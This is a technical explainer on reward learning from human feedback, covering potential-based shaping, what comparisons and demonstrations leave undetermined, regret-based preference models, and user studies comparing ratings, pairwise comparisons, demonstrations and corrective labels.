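The discount factor γ weights the next step's reward relative to the present one, and it is 1 in this example. The potential is −0.3 times the distance to the door. When the bonuses are summed over a run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The first is the same for every policy, because the robot can't change where it starts. The last must be zero when the run ends, as it is at the door. Ng and colleagues prove that with a bonus of this form, a policy is optimal for the new reward exactly when it is optimal for the old one. They also prove that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus can make a bad policy optimal.

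A safe bonus can't change the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect as giving the learner better initial estimates of how much reward each move leads to. The designer's knowledge of the map can greatly speed up learning, but it gives the learner no information about which deliveries are good.

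### What comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains uncertain about a reward after unlimited feedback of each kind. For noisy comparisons, this depends on what people compare. If they compare whole runs from the same start, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons determine the rewards along those runs up to a potential-based bonus, which doesn't affect the best policy.

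Comparisons between clips of equal length leave a more troublesome gap because they can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which raises both totals equally. This doesn't matter if all runs have the same length, but it can if runs end on arrival. Under the robot's original formula, which gives 0.1 per cell of progress, a clean delivery in 40 steps scores 4 and pacing back and forth for 100 steps scores 0. If the learned reward is 0.2 too high at every step, the delivery scores 12 and the pacing 20. The learner would then learn not to deliver, even though it had predicted every comparison correctly.

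Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and suggest it may partly explain why researchers often force all runs to have the same length. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people could compare clips of every length, including an empty clip that scores zero, their answers would determine the reward of every possible move.

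Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the runs. This is enough when the robot can choose its run directly, but it may not be when chance affects the outcome. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action scores 0, and a risky one scores either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is better. If the high score is 9 instead of 11, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A person would rank the outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the ranking can't show which action is better.

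In theory, how often the supervisor errs reveals the size of the gaps, which solves this problem. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer the safe result to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a prize of 9 about once in 8,000. Nobody will collect enough answers to see the difference, and occasional accidental answers would hide it anyway. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering the gaps this way depends on the exact form of the noise as well as on infinite data. It is more practical to ask people about gambles directly, for example whether they prefer the safe result or an even chance of 11 and −10.

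### What demonstrations leave open

Even a perfect driver's demonstrations reveal little about the rewards in places the driver never visits. An alley the driver never enters could be slightly slow or full of broken glass. The demonstrations only rule out rewards that would have made entering the alley the better choice. Many different rewards therefore fit the same demonstrations when inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a reward from them.

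The learner also can't tell much from demonstrations about how much things matter. A driver who takes a two-step detour around a flower bed shows that crossing it is worse than taking two extra steps, but it could be as bad as three extra steps or three hundred. Labels on the robot's own runs fill in the missing situations, but each one still shows only which move is best. Mistakes can help, as they do with comparisons. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations reveal much more about the size of the rewards if the driver makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, in a known proportion.

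A program that only has to find the best policy in the same environment can tolerate the ambiguity in most kinds of feedback. The main exception is error-free comparisons. Using the reward in a new environment is harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on where a move leads, demonstrations may leave it almost entirely undetermined wherever the new environment responds differently to the same moves. For example, a robot that learned from demonstrations in a dry town may have no reliable reward for streets where it slides on ice. Human experts and judges rarely behave exactly as these models assume, so the uncertainty can be greater in practice.

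### Summed reward or regret

So far, the supervisor has judged a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the most reward that the robot can still earn from situation s. If moves have predictable results, then

regret of a clip = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

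Suppose the reward is 10 for delivery and −0.1 per step, with no bonus. Two clips begin 10 cells from the door, where V is 9. In the first, the robot moves two cells closer, and V rises to 9.2. In the second, it moves two cells further away, and V falls to 8.8. Both clips have a summed reward of −0.2, so the usual summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the value of β. The regrets are 0 and 0.4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 60% chance, which would rise with a larger β.

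Knox and colleagues compare two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because only the second contains any damage, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

To test whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's preferences, the researchers taught people recruited online to play a delivery game with four moves on a 10 × 10 grid. The instructions expressed every reward in dollars, so the researchers knew which scores the players had in mind. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the person's actual answer, was 0.69 for pure guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These averages correspond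 to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

The choice of model mattered more when data were scarce. With small sets of human answers, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal deliveries, although the regret model usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best policies. The constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined is no longer a problem, because any constant that changes the best behaviour also changes the regrets.

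Regret is more complicated to use than summed reward. The supervisor has to recognise good play, which is harder for a novice, and the program has to work out the best possible behaviour under each reward it considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation for this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the simplicity of summed reward as a reason for its continued appeal.

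The two models are also closely related, because a clip's regret with the sign reversed is its summed reward plus a potential-based bonus, with V as the potential. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. The program then learns a reward that includes this bonus. By the shaping theorem, an exact version of that reward would have the same best policies as the original, though the unknown constant could still cause problems in tasks that end on success.

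Both models make the same prediction when two complete runs have the same start and nothing is left to earn at the end, at least if moves have predictable results. This covers many comparisons between two finished answers from a language model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* likewise notes that the most common way of training language models on preferences can follow from either assumption. The difference between the models matters most for short clips like those in the robot experiments. A supervisor who always prefers the robot that is heading for the door may be consistent, but a program that counts only the rewards inside the clips will treat those preferences as noise.

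## Experiments on human judgement: comparing against scoring

How much a comparison or a rating tells the learner depends on how often people get it wrong. Several groups of researchers have measured this for both by having people compare and score the same material. In most of these experiments, people were more consistent when they compared, but the advantage was often small and nearly vanished in tasks that involved a lot of reading.

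### A private scale

A rating depends on the supervisor's private scale, which can drift from one run to the next. Suppose one run deserves a 7 and another a 6, but the supervisor rates the first in the morning, when they are a point too strict, and the second after lunch, when they are a point too generous. The better run then gets a 6 and the worse one a 7. In a comparison, the supervisor's strictness affects both runs equally and cancels out.

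The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a mathematical model of comparisons in 1927. In its simplest version,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((w_A − w_B)/σ)

Here w is the quality of an item, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in a comparison. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) calls the differences between the two models minor.

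Experiments on perception give some reason to think that private scales are poor. In an absolute identification task, people learn a number for each tone or line in a set, then try to give the right number when one appears alone. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), note that people do this surprisingly badly, considering how well they can tell the same items apart. They propose that people don't store absolute magnitudes, but judge how far each tone is from the previous one and work out its number from the previous tone's correct number. If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems two steps higher, the answer is 6.

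On this account, a score is a comparison with whatever came before. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong effects of this kind when people sorted simple stimuli into categories, as they report in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*. Someone who rates robot runs is probably worse off than the people in these experiments, because nobody tells them the correct score for the last run. In a direct comparison, the other item is at least explicit and the same for every judge.

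Psychologists dispute the explanation. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) objects that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replies that with better parameter estimates the model predicts the main effects, although it underestimates how much accuracy improves after a large jump between items. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, concede that people need some long-term knowledge when the items are unevenly spaced. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence that relative judgement plays no such role in these tasks. The dispute is about how people arrive at a number, and all these models try to explain why people do it badly.

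Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that, even after careful training, rating scales differ between people and for the same person on different days. They describe a well-known collection of rated images whose makers held seven rating sessions, one for each set of images with the same kind of distortion. The scales didn't match across sessions, so the makers had to run eight more experiments to align them.

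### Seven tasks, two tables

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested scoring against comparing directly, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned to score or compare. Scorers gave a number for every item, such as a person's age. Comparers saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number, such as the older person.

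To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. If someone guessed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, that counted as picking the second person as older. Two equal scores counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the results again, with some of the numbers changed. In each cell below, the figure for comparing comes first.

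| Task | Errors, 2014 version | Errors, 2015 version | Median time, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Pitch of 10 piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Ages of 10 people in photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Relevance of 20 image search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
| 16 distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
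| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Quality of 10 product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

In the 2014 version, comparing does better than scoring on every task. In the 2015 version, it does better on six and slightly worse on taglines. The biggest change is in city distances, where its advantage shrinks from 29 points to 3. The later figures are presumably corrections, but they aren't certain to be right. Both versions report the same rank correlation, 0.085, for the distance ranking from five people's pooled scores, which means almost 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That fits the 2014 advantage better than the 2015 one. The safest reading is that comparing helped with distances by an unknown amount.

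With about 50 people in each group and only a few items, a difference of two points in either direction could easily be chance. The clear advantages are for circles and piano notes, which are close to the simple stimuli in the psychological experiments. The two methods did about equally well on taglines and spelling, which both require reading.

Comparers also got through the same items sooner, but they didn't necessarily answer faster, because the times are for the whole task. If each item appeared in just one pair, comparers gave half as many answers as scorers. They would then have taken about 6 seconds per comparison of ages, against 7 seconds per estimate, and about 50 seconds per comparison of taglines, against 34 per rating.

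### Why turning scores into comparisons doesn't help

A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule these results out. Under this theorem, processing data cannot add information to it. Anyone who has a set of scores can sort them and read off every comparison, so the scores must contain at least as much information as the comparisons. By this argument, asking for comparisons could never give a better result.

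The theorem holds only for comparisons computed from scores. In the experiment, people looked at two items and chose between them. If they had chosen by scoring each item and subtracting, their error rates should have matched those of the converted scores, but for circles they made about a third as many errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by scoring first, so a comparison can contain information that the same person's scores would have lost.

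This removes the argument that scores must be better, but it doesn't show that they are worse, because scores also show how far apart two items are. Converting age guesses of 34 and 71 to a comparison preserves which person looks older but discards the 37-year gap.

### How many answers each method needs

To weigh the lower noise of comparisons against the finer detail of scores, Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately each method recovers the true qualities of a set of items. Suppose people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and each score has random noise with standard deviation σ_c. Each item then gets n/d scores, and the average squared error per item is

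d σ_c² / n

With 10 items and 100 scores, for example, this is a tenth of the squared noise in a single score.

For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, with noise σ as in Thurstone's model, the 2014 theorem puts the smallest error that any method can guarantee between

0.0008 κ × d σ² / n and (5/κ²) × d σ² / n

The number κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. If B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average, then κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)).

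The errors from comparing and from scoring both grow in proportion to the number of items and shrink in proportion to the number of answers. So although a comparison gives at most one bit and a score can give several, comparisons don't fall further behind as a project grows. Which method is better depends only on the noise and the spread of the items, so a designer can measure the noise in a small trial with known answers and then choose.

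The constants are too loose for the designer to find the crossover. If σ equals B, then κ is about 0.022, and the two bounds are 0.00002 and 10,000 times dσ²/n. The theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and that scoring is better only if the noise in a score is less than half a percent of the noise in a comparison. Every realistic case falls in between. The 2015 version has the same problem and leaves the exact boundary to future work.

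Under a standard large-sample approximation, the error from comparing items of similar quality is about 0.79 × dσ²/n, so comparing is better than scoring when σ is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If people compared by scoring both items and subtracting, σ would be 1.41 times σ_c, and they would need 57% more comparisons than scores for the same accuracy. Comparing therefore has to be at least 20% less noisy than subtracting scores to be better than scoring. If the effort is in looking at items rather than answering, σ has to be below 0.8 times σ_c, because each comparison requires looking at two items. Comparisons do worse than this when the items are far apart in quality, because most of the answers are predictable.

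Shah and colleagues also tried both methods on their own data. They repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated the items' qualities from each group's answers, and checked the estimates against the true values. The squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores for distances, 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling. Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks, although scores were slightly better at recovering the sizes of the differences in spelling.

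The choice of pairs also affects the error. If people compare each item only with its neighbours in a list, small errors add up along the chain. Shah and colleagues prove that the total error then grows at least with the cube of the number of items, instead of the square. Comparing every item with one common reference item avoids the long chains and is enough to keep the growth to the square.

### Gestures, posters and paintings

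Judging a robot's movements is more like judging an animation than guessing the area of a circle. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested both scoring and pairwise comparison on videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from three machine learning models. They recruited 130 people and kept the 100 who passed attention checks. Everyone judged ten pairs of videos by both methods, some starting with scoring and others with comparison. They rated how human-like the avatar was in each video from 1 to 5, and they chose the video in each pair where it was more human-like or answered "equal".

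For averages over 12 people, reliability was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a single person's answer, a different measure of agreement was 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings, so individual judges agreed only weakly by either method. Part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.62 may arise because the measure used for the averages treats two people as disagreeing if one person's ratings are all a point lower than the other's. This matters if someone mixes raw scores from different people, but less if a program first adjusts each person's scores to a common average and spread.

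People took about 25 seconds per page to compare two videos and 31 seconds to rate two. Only the comparison page let them play both videos at once, which may explain the difference. They also gave two ratings on each rating page but made only one choice on each comparison page. When asked which method they preferred, 56% chose comparing, which is not significantly more than half. Both methods led to the same conclusions about which model's gestures were better.

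Wolfert and Kucherenko mention a study by Clark and others that found a larger time saving. People judged physical strength from pictures of male bodies, and comparisons took 67% less time than ratings while giving closely correlated results.

Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 people to judge ten popular posters of paintings in three ways: rating each from one to five stars, giving each any positive number they liked, and choosing between the two posters in every possible pair. A program then turned each person's answers into three rankings, one for each method, and showed them in random order without saying which method each came from. Of the people who had a favourite, 243 picked the ranking from their comparisons, 107 the one from their stars and 98 the one from their free numbers.

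The ranking from comparisons rested on more answers than the others, because ten posters make 45 pairs and the other methods collected only ten answers each. Five star levels also can't separate ten posters, so the star rankings must have contained ties. Comparing took the longest in total. People tended to favour the ranking from whichever method they had used last, although the comparison ranking was the favourite in every order of the three methods. The experiment shows that 45 comparisons describe someone's taste better than ten ratings, but it doesn't show that one comparison is better than one rating.

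The most careful and most recent of these studies is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works. The same five experts rated and compared each work on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition. The experts first rated all the paintings from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to show what each score meant. After a two-day break, they compared about half of all possible pairs.

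The agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. The comparison rankings used much more data, because each painting received one rating per expert and aspect but took part in about 24 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs. The agreement per choice, corrected for chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared them directly, and on 29% when the choices came from their ratings. Comparisons therefore kept a modest advantage for single judgements, which was larger for vague qualities, such as the mood of a painting, than for its colours.

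Even with reference paintings in view, the experts used the scale very differently, so the problem of private scales affects specialists too. The average score ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

However, the comparisons took disproportionately long, at 108 hours in total against about 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five, while the ratings of three experts correlated 0.91 with the ratings of all five. By these totals, one expert needed over seven hours to compare the paintings, and three experts together needed about an hour and a half to rate them. The two correlations refer to different panels, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone paying by the hour could reasonably hire more raters instead of asking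 for comparisons. The experts also already knew the paintings when they compared them, which may have made their comparisons more consistent.

### Judging text

These experiments provide limited evidence about text, which is what language models produce. Among the tasks of Shah and colleagues, the taglines are closest to language model output, and comparing had no clear advantage there. The disagreement rate of 44% is close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Taglines are also only a few words long. A judge comparing two long answers has to remember the first while reading the second, which makes comparing harder.

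In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described pictures. They rated captions from 1 to 5, compared captions of different pictures, and compared two captions of the same picture, with ten questions of each kind. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison 9.5. Most of that difference comes from one slow rater. Without that person, ratings averaged 9.0 seconds and comparisons of different pictures 8.9. Minni and colleagues point out that comparing doubles the reading, so the decision itself may be quicker than the totals suggest. For a long text, though, most of the work is reading.

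Two people agreed on 95% of comparisons between captions of different pictures and 90% of comparisons between captions of the same picture, compared with 85% for choices derived from their ratings. But many of the different-picture comparisons were easy, with captions on average 2.6 points apart on the five-point scale. Captions of the same picture were only 1.2 points apart, and people agreed less often. Someone training a language model usually needs people to choose between two answers to the same question, which is closer to the harder same-picture comparisons.

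Studies of machine translation have had mixed results. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) found that five-point ratings and pairwise preferences were about equally reliable, but that ratings were more reliable once they had standardised each person's scores. This is the adjustment for strict and generous raters described above, and it needs no extra ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Song and others in which people agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one translation at a time. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because marking errors is a different task from giving a grade.

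Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and others in which the same people rated and ranked the same items, and their ratings contradicted their rankings on a substantial fraction of them. People may be fairly consistent under either method and still express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to rate or rank.

### Choices that go in circles

Each comparison can be easy and the whole set still make no sense. Suppose three delivery runs are equally good except for their speed and the damage they do:

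- Run A takes 60 steps and crosses no flower beds.
- Run B takes 50 steps and crosses one cell of flower bed.
- Run C takes 40 steps and crosses two cells.

A supervisor who thinks one cell hardly matters will prefer B to A and C to B, because each is faster. But the difference in damage between A and C is too large to ignore, so the supervisor prefers A to C. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since A would have to score lower than B, B lower than C, and C lower than A.

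The psychologist Amos Tversky produced circles like this in 1969 with gambles that differed slightly in odds and prizes. People chose the bigger prize when the odds were nearly the same and the better odds when the odds clearly differed. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the same general explanation, that items have more than one aspect and different aspects decide different comparisons.

How often people's choices are circular depends on the material. Among the experts on Chinese painting, between 0.1% and 4.5% of each person's triples were circular, compared with 25% for random choices without ties. These experts judged one aspect at a time, which probably helped. When they saw the same pair again later, they repeated their choice 78% to 93% of the time. A supervisor who has to weigh speed, damage and safety in a single answer may be less consistent.

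Ratings can never be circular, because numbers always have an order, but that doesn't mean the judgement behind them is better. The supervisor who can't decide how much a flower bed matters will give scores that depend on which runs came before, and no one can tell this from the scores alone.

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula treats circular choices as random errors. It will give the three runs similar scores, which won't reflect the supervisor's clear preference for A over C.

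### Easy pairs and close pairs

High agreement is easy to get by asking about pairs with an obvious answer, but a learner gains little from such pairs. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against them and recommend pairs so close in quality that people sometimes disagree, because disagreement shows the size of the gap. Careful design therefore produces less consistent answers. Agreement of 95% on one set of pairs and 80% on another doesn't mean that the first group judged better.

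When two items are close in quality, small influences can also decide the answer, such as which item is on the left or which the person saw first. Experimenters usually randomise the positions, which stops the bias from favouring any item but leaves it as extra noise.

### Other ways to ask

The simplest remedy for close pairs is to let people call a tie. Zhao and colleagues model such answers with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula by Davidson. For two items whose hidden scores differ by g,

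P(tie) = ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν)

Here ν describes how readily people call ties. With ν = 1, the chance of a tie is 33% for equal items, 31% for a gap of 1 and 24% for a gap of 2, so a tie is weak evidence that the gap is small. People also have different ideas of what counts as a tie. Some of the painting experts never called a tie, while one expert called ties in over a quarter of cases. Those who called more ties agreed less with the others. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise forcing a choice, mainly because ties make the analysis harder.

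People can also say how strongly they prefer one item, for example "much better" or "slightly better", which would directly show the size of the gap. But each person then has to decide how big a difference counts as "much better", so the answers again depend on a private scale.

In difference scaling, which Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend for items that vary widely in quality, people see two pairs and say which pair differs more. *Comparing Comparisons* applies a similar idea to robot behaviour. The supervisor sees two pairs of runs, says which pair is easier to compare, and then compares only that one. If A against B is easier than C against D, the learner can infer that the gap between A and B is larger. This spares the supervisor the harder comparison, but they have to watch four runs instead of two. A pair may also be easy to compare for reasons other than a large gap, for instance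 because the two runs look alike except for one obvious mistake.

Showing more items at once can save time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that sorts clips of a simulated robot into groups of similar behaviour. The user can pick two groups, remove clips that don't belong, and say which group is better. That one judgement yields several preferences. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning tried this display and a standard pairwise one, using each for 21 minutes. They produced an average of 381 preferences with groups and 204 with pairs, with error rates of 10.8% and 12.8%. Preferences from the same group judgement are not independent, so the 87% increase in their number overstates the gain in information. The users found the new display more efficient but harder to use,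 and the one who did best with it called it more cognitively demanding.

Shah and colleagues prove that when people choose the best item from a small set, the error depends on the number of items and answers in the same way as with pairs. Larger sets can reduce the error only by a constant factor, and they make each choice harder.

Comparisons can show which paintings people prefer, but not whether any of them is good, so Zhao and colleagues combined comparisons with ratings. They took the order of the paintings from the comparisons and used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points for the scale. Two ways of calculating the final scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

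## User studies of people who demonstrate and correct

DAgger's guarantees assume that an expert gives the same answers whether controlling the robot or watching it. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with ten people who taught a robot arm. The arm learned more from runs they controlled than from runs they labelled, and their labels often differed from what they did when controlling the arm.

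### Driving the arm or labelling its runs

The robot arm had to push one object out of a cluster of four until the object's centre was at least 10 cm from the others' centres. The arm could turn at its base and extend or retract, and a neural network chose both movements from an overhead camera image. The participants were Berkeley students who knew some robotics but not the learning methods being tested.

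After practising both methods, each student drove the arm through the task 20 times with a game controller. These demonstrations were the starting data for two policies. For the first policy, the student drove another 40 runs. For the second, the policy controlled the arm for 20 runs, the student labelled them, and the network was retrained, then the cycle was repeated with 20 more runs. To label a run, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to mark how the arm should have moved. The order of the two methods varied between students, and the experiment took about two hours per person.

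The researchers then tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labels.

To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the robot arm through five more runs each and then label those runs, trying to match their own steering. The correlation between labels and steering was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in or out. Squaring these correlations shows that the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation and 5% in the other movement. The students had steered into these situations themselves, so unfamiliar situations can't explain the mismatch.

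Nobody drove the same arrangement twice, so these correlations have no baseline for how well two drives would match. The lower figure may also exaggerate the problem, because if a student pushed forward at a nearly constant speed, there was little variation for the labels to match.

### Two explanations

Laskey and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is that labellers get no feedback. Someone driving the robot can see when a push is too weak to move an object and push harder, but someone labelling a video has to predict the effect of a movement the robot never makes.

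The other is that the robot's mistakes take it into situations that require more complicated behaviour. In their own runs, the students mostly pushed forward and to the side. The robot wandered over the table, and recovering could mean backing away or turning sharply. The network had to learn all this from the same number of runs.

Each kind of network was tested on ten held-out runs of the kind of data it was trained on. The average error was 3.4 mm and 0.014 radians of rotation with labels, and 2.1 mm and 0.009 radians without them. The higher error with labels fits either explanation, because inconsistent labels are as hard to predict as complicated behaviour.

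In simulations, a program acted as the supervisor, which removed human error. On 100 random grid maps, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty cells, and 16% of its moves did not go as intended. With a simple linear classifier as the policy, DAgger did better than cloning, although neither matched the supervisor. With a decision tree 100 levels deep, both methods reached the supervisor's performance at the same rate. This agrees with the later proof by Foster and colleagues for policies that can match the expert exactly.

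The two methods also learned at similar rates when 30% of the labels were random. These errors affected only the recorded labels, unlike the slips in Sriraman and colleagues' model, which sent the demonstrations off course.

### How DAgger can settle on the wrong policy

In another simulation, an object had to travel to a target and became four times as heavy beyond a certain boundary. The supervisor never crossed the boundary, so a single linear steering rule could copy its demonstrations. DAgger's policies did cross it and collected labels there that required a different rule. No single linear rule fitted both regions, and DAgger never matched the supervisor, while cloning did.

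Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can stay with a worse policy however many labels it receives. In their example, a robot passes three forks, and its policy must choose the same direction at all of them. The expert goes left at the first fork, then keeps left on the left branch and right on the right branch. An attempt to go left at the first fork fails a quarter of the time and sends the robot right, so three quarters of demonstrations have the labels left, left, left, and the rest have left, right, right.

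Cloning chooses the more common label, so with enough demonstrations it always goes left, which is the best available policy. DAgger begins with a few demonstrations. If it begins with one, there is a 25% chance that the labels are "left", "right", "right". The policy then always goes right, so every later run takes the right branch and receives the same three labels. Two of every three labels are therefore "right", and the policy never changes. With ten initial demonstrations, the chance of starting with this policy is only about 1 in 2,400.

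This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ross and colleagues, which compares DAgger with the best policy for the situations it has collected. Always going right is the best policy for runs on the right branch. A more flexible policy could solve the problem by going left at the first fork and right afterwards.

### Limits of the ten-person study

Ten students and one pushing task are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The students also drove with a game controller but labelled with a mouse, so the interface may explain part of the difference. They labelled for only two rounds, whereas the racing policy of Ross and colleagues kept improving over about 15 rounds of a person's labels. The comparison also matched the number of runs rather than the time people spent. Watching a video at half speed takes at least twice as long as the run, so counting time could make labelling look even worse.

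A larger study supports the finding that people are poor at labelling runs they don't control. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) showed 34 people recorded runs of a simulated car driving to an orange ball. The participants turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, but the car did not respond. Compared with the correct steering, which a path planner supplied, some people turned too far or not far enough, and some turned too early or too late.

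These habits were regular enough for a program to correct. The program learned a numerical profile of each person and used that profile to predict how far each label was from the planner's answer. On a run outside the training data, this improved the labels by 63%. Disagreement between people can therefore hide fairly consistent individual habits, as with strict and generous raters. But the correction requires practice runs with known answers, and it treats any deliberate departure from the planner's shortest route as an error. Schrum and colleagues had not yet trained a car on the corrected labels.

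### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, start from the view that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons but are less accurate. Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to find roughly the right reward and comparisons to refine it.

At first, every set of feature weights w is equally plausible. After a demonstration with total features Φ, the probability of each set becomes

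P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w · Φ)

Weights that give the demonstration a high score become more probable. The program then generates two runs, the person picks the better one, and the program updates the probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues set β, the person's reliability, to 0.02 for demonstrations and effectively to 1 for comparisons. The greater accuracy of comparisons is therefore partly an assumption of the method.

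With simulated users, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing task and 20 with a robot arm. For the arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, which the researchers attribute to the task being hard to demonstrate well.

Fifteen people then tried the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. For the demonstrations, people steered the arm from a keyboard. Afterwards, each person watched the arm perform the task in a new layout under both learned rewards.

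People significantly preferred the combined method, both for how well the arm did the task and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). Many had struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". In several cases, the reward learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the block that the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

People did not rate the combined method as significantly easier (p = 0.30). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. One person also found it hard to see how the two runs differed. The study had no comparisons-only group, so it shows the benefit of adding comparisons to a demonstration, but not how comparisons perform alone.

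### Questions that are easy to answer

Bıyık and colleagues traced the confusing questions to the way the program chose them. The original method looked for pairs whose answer it could not predict. By that standard, two identical runs are an ideal question, because each answer has a 50% chance. A better measure subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

information = (program's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's average uncertainty about the answer)

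For two identical runs, both terms are 1 bit and the information is zero. Suppose instead that the program shows the delivery robot's supervisor a fast run straight through the flower beds and a slow run around them. If the program has no estimate of whether the supervisor cares about the beds, it can't predict the answer, but the supervisor will probably find it obvious, so the question provides nearly a full bit of information.

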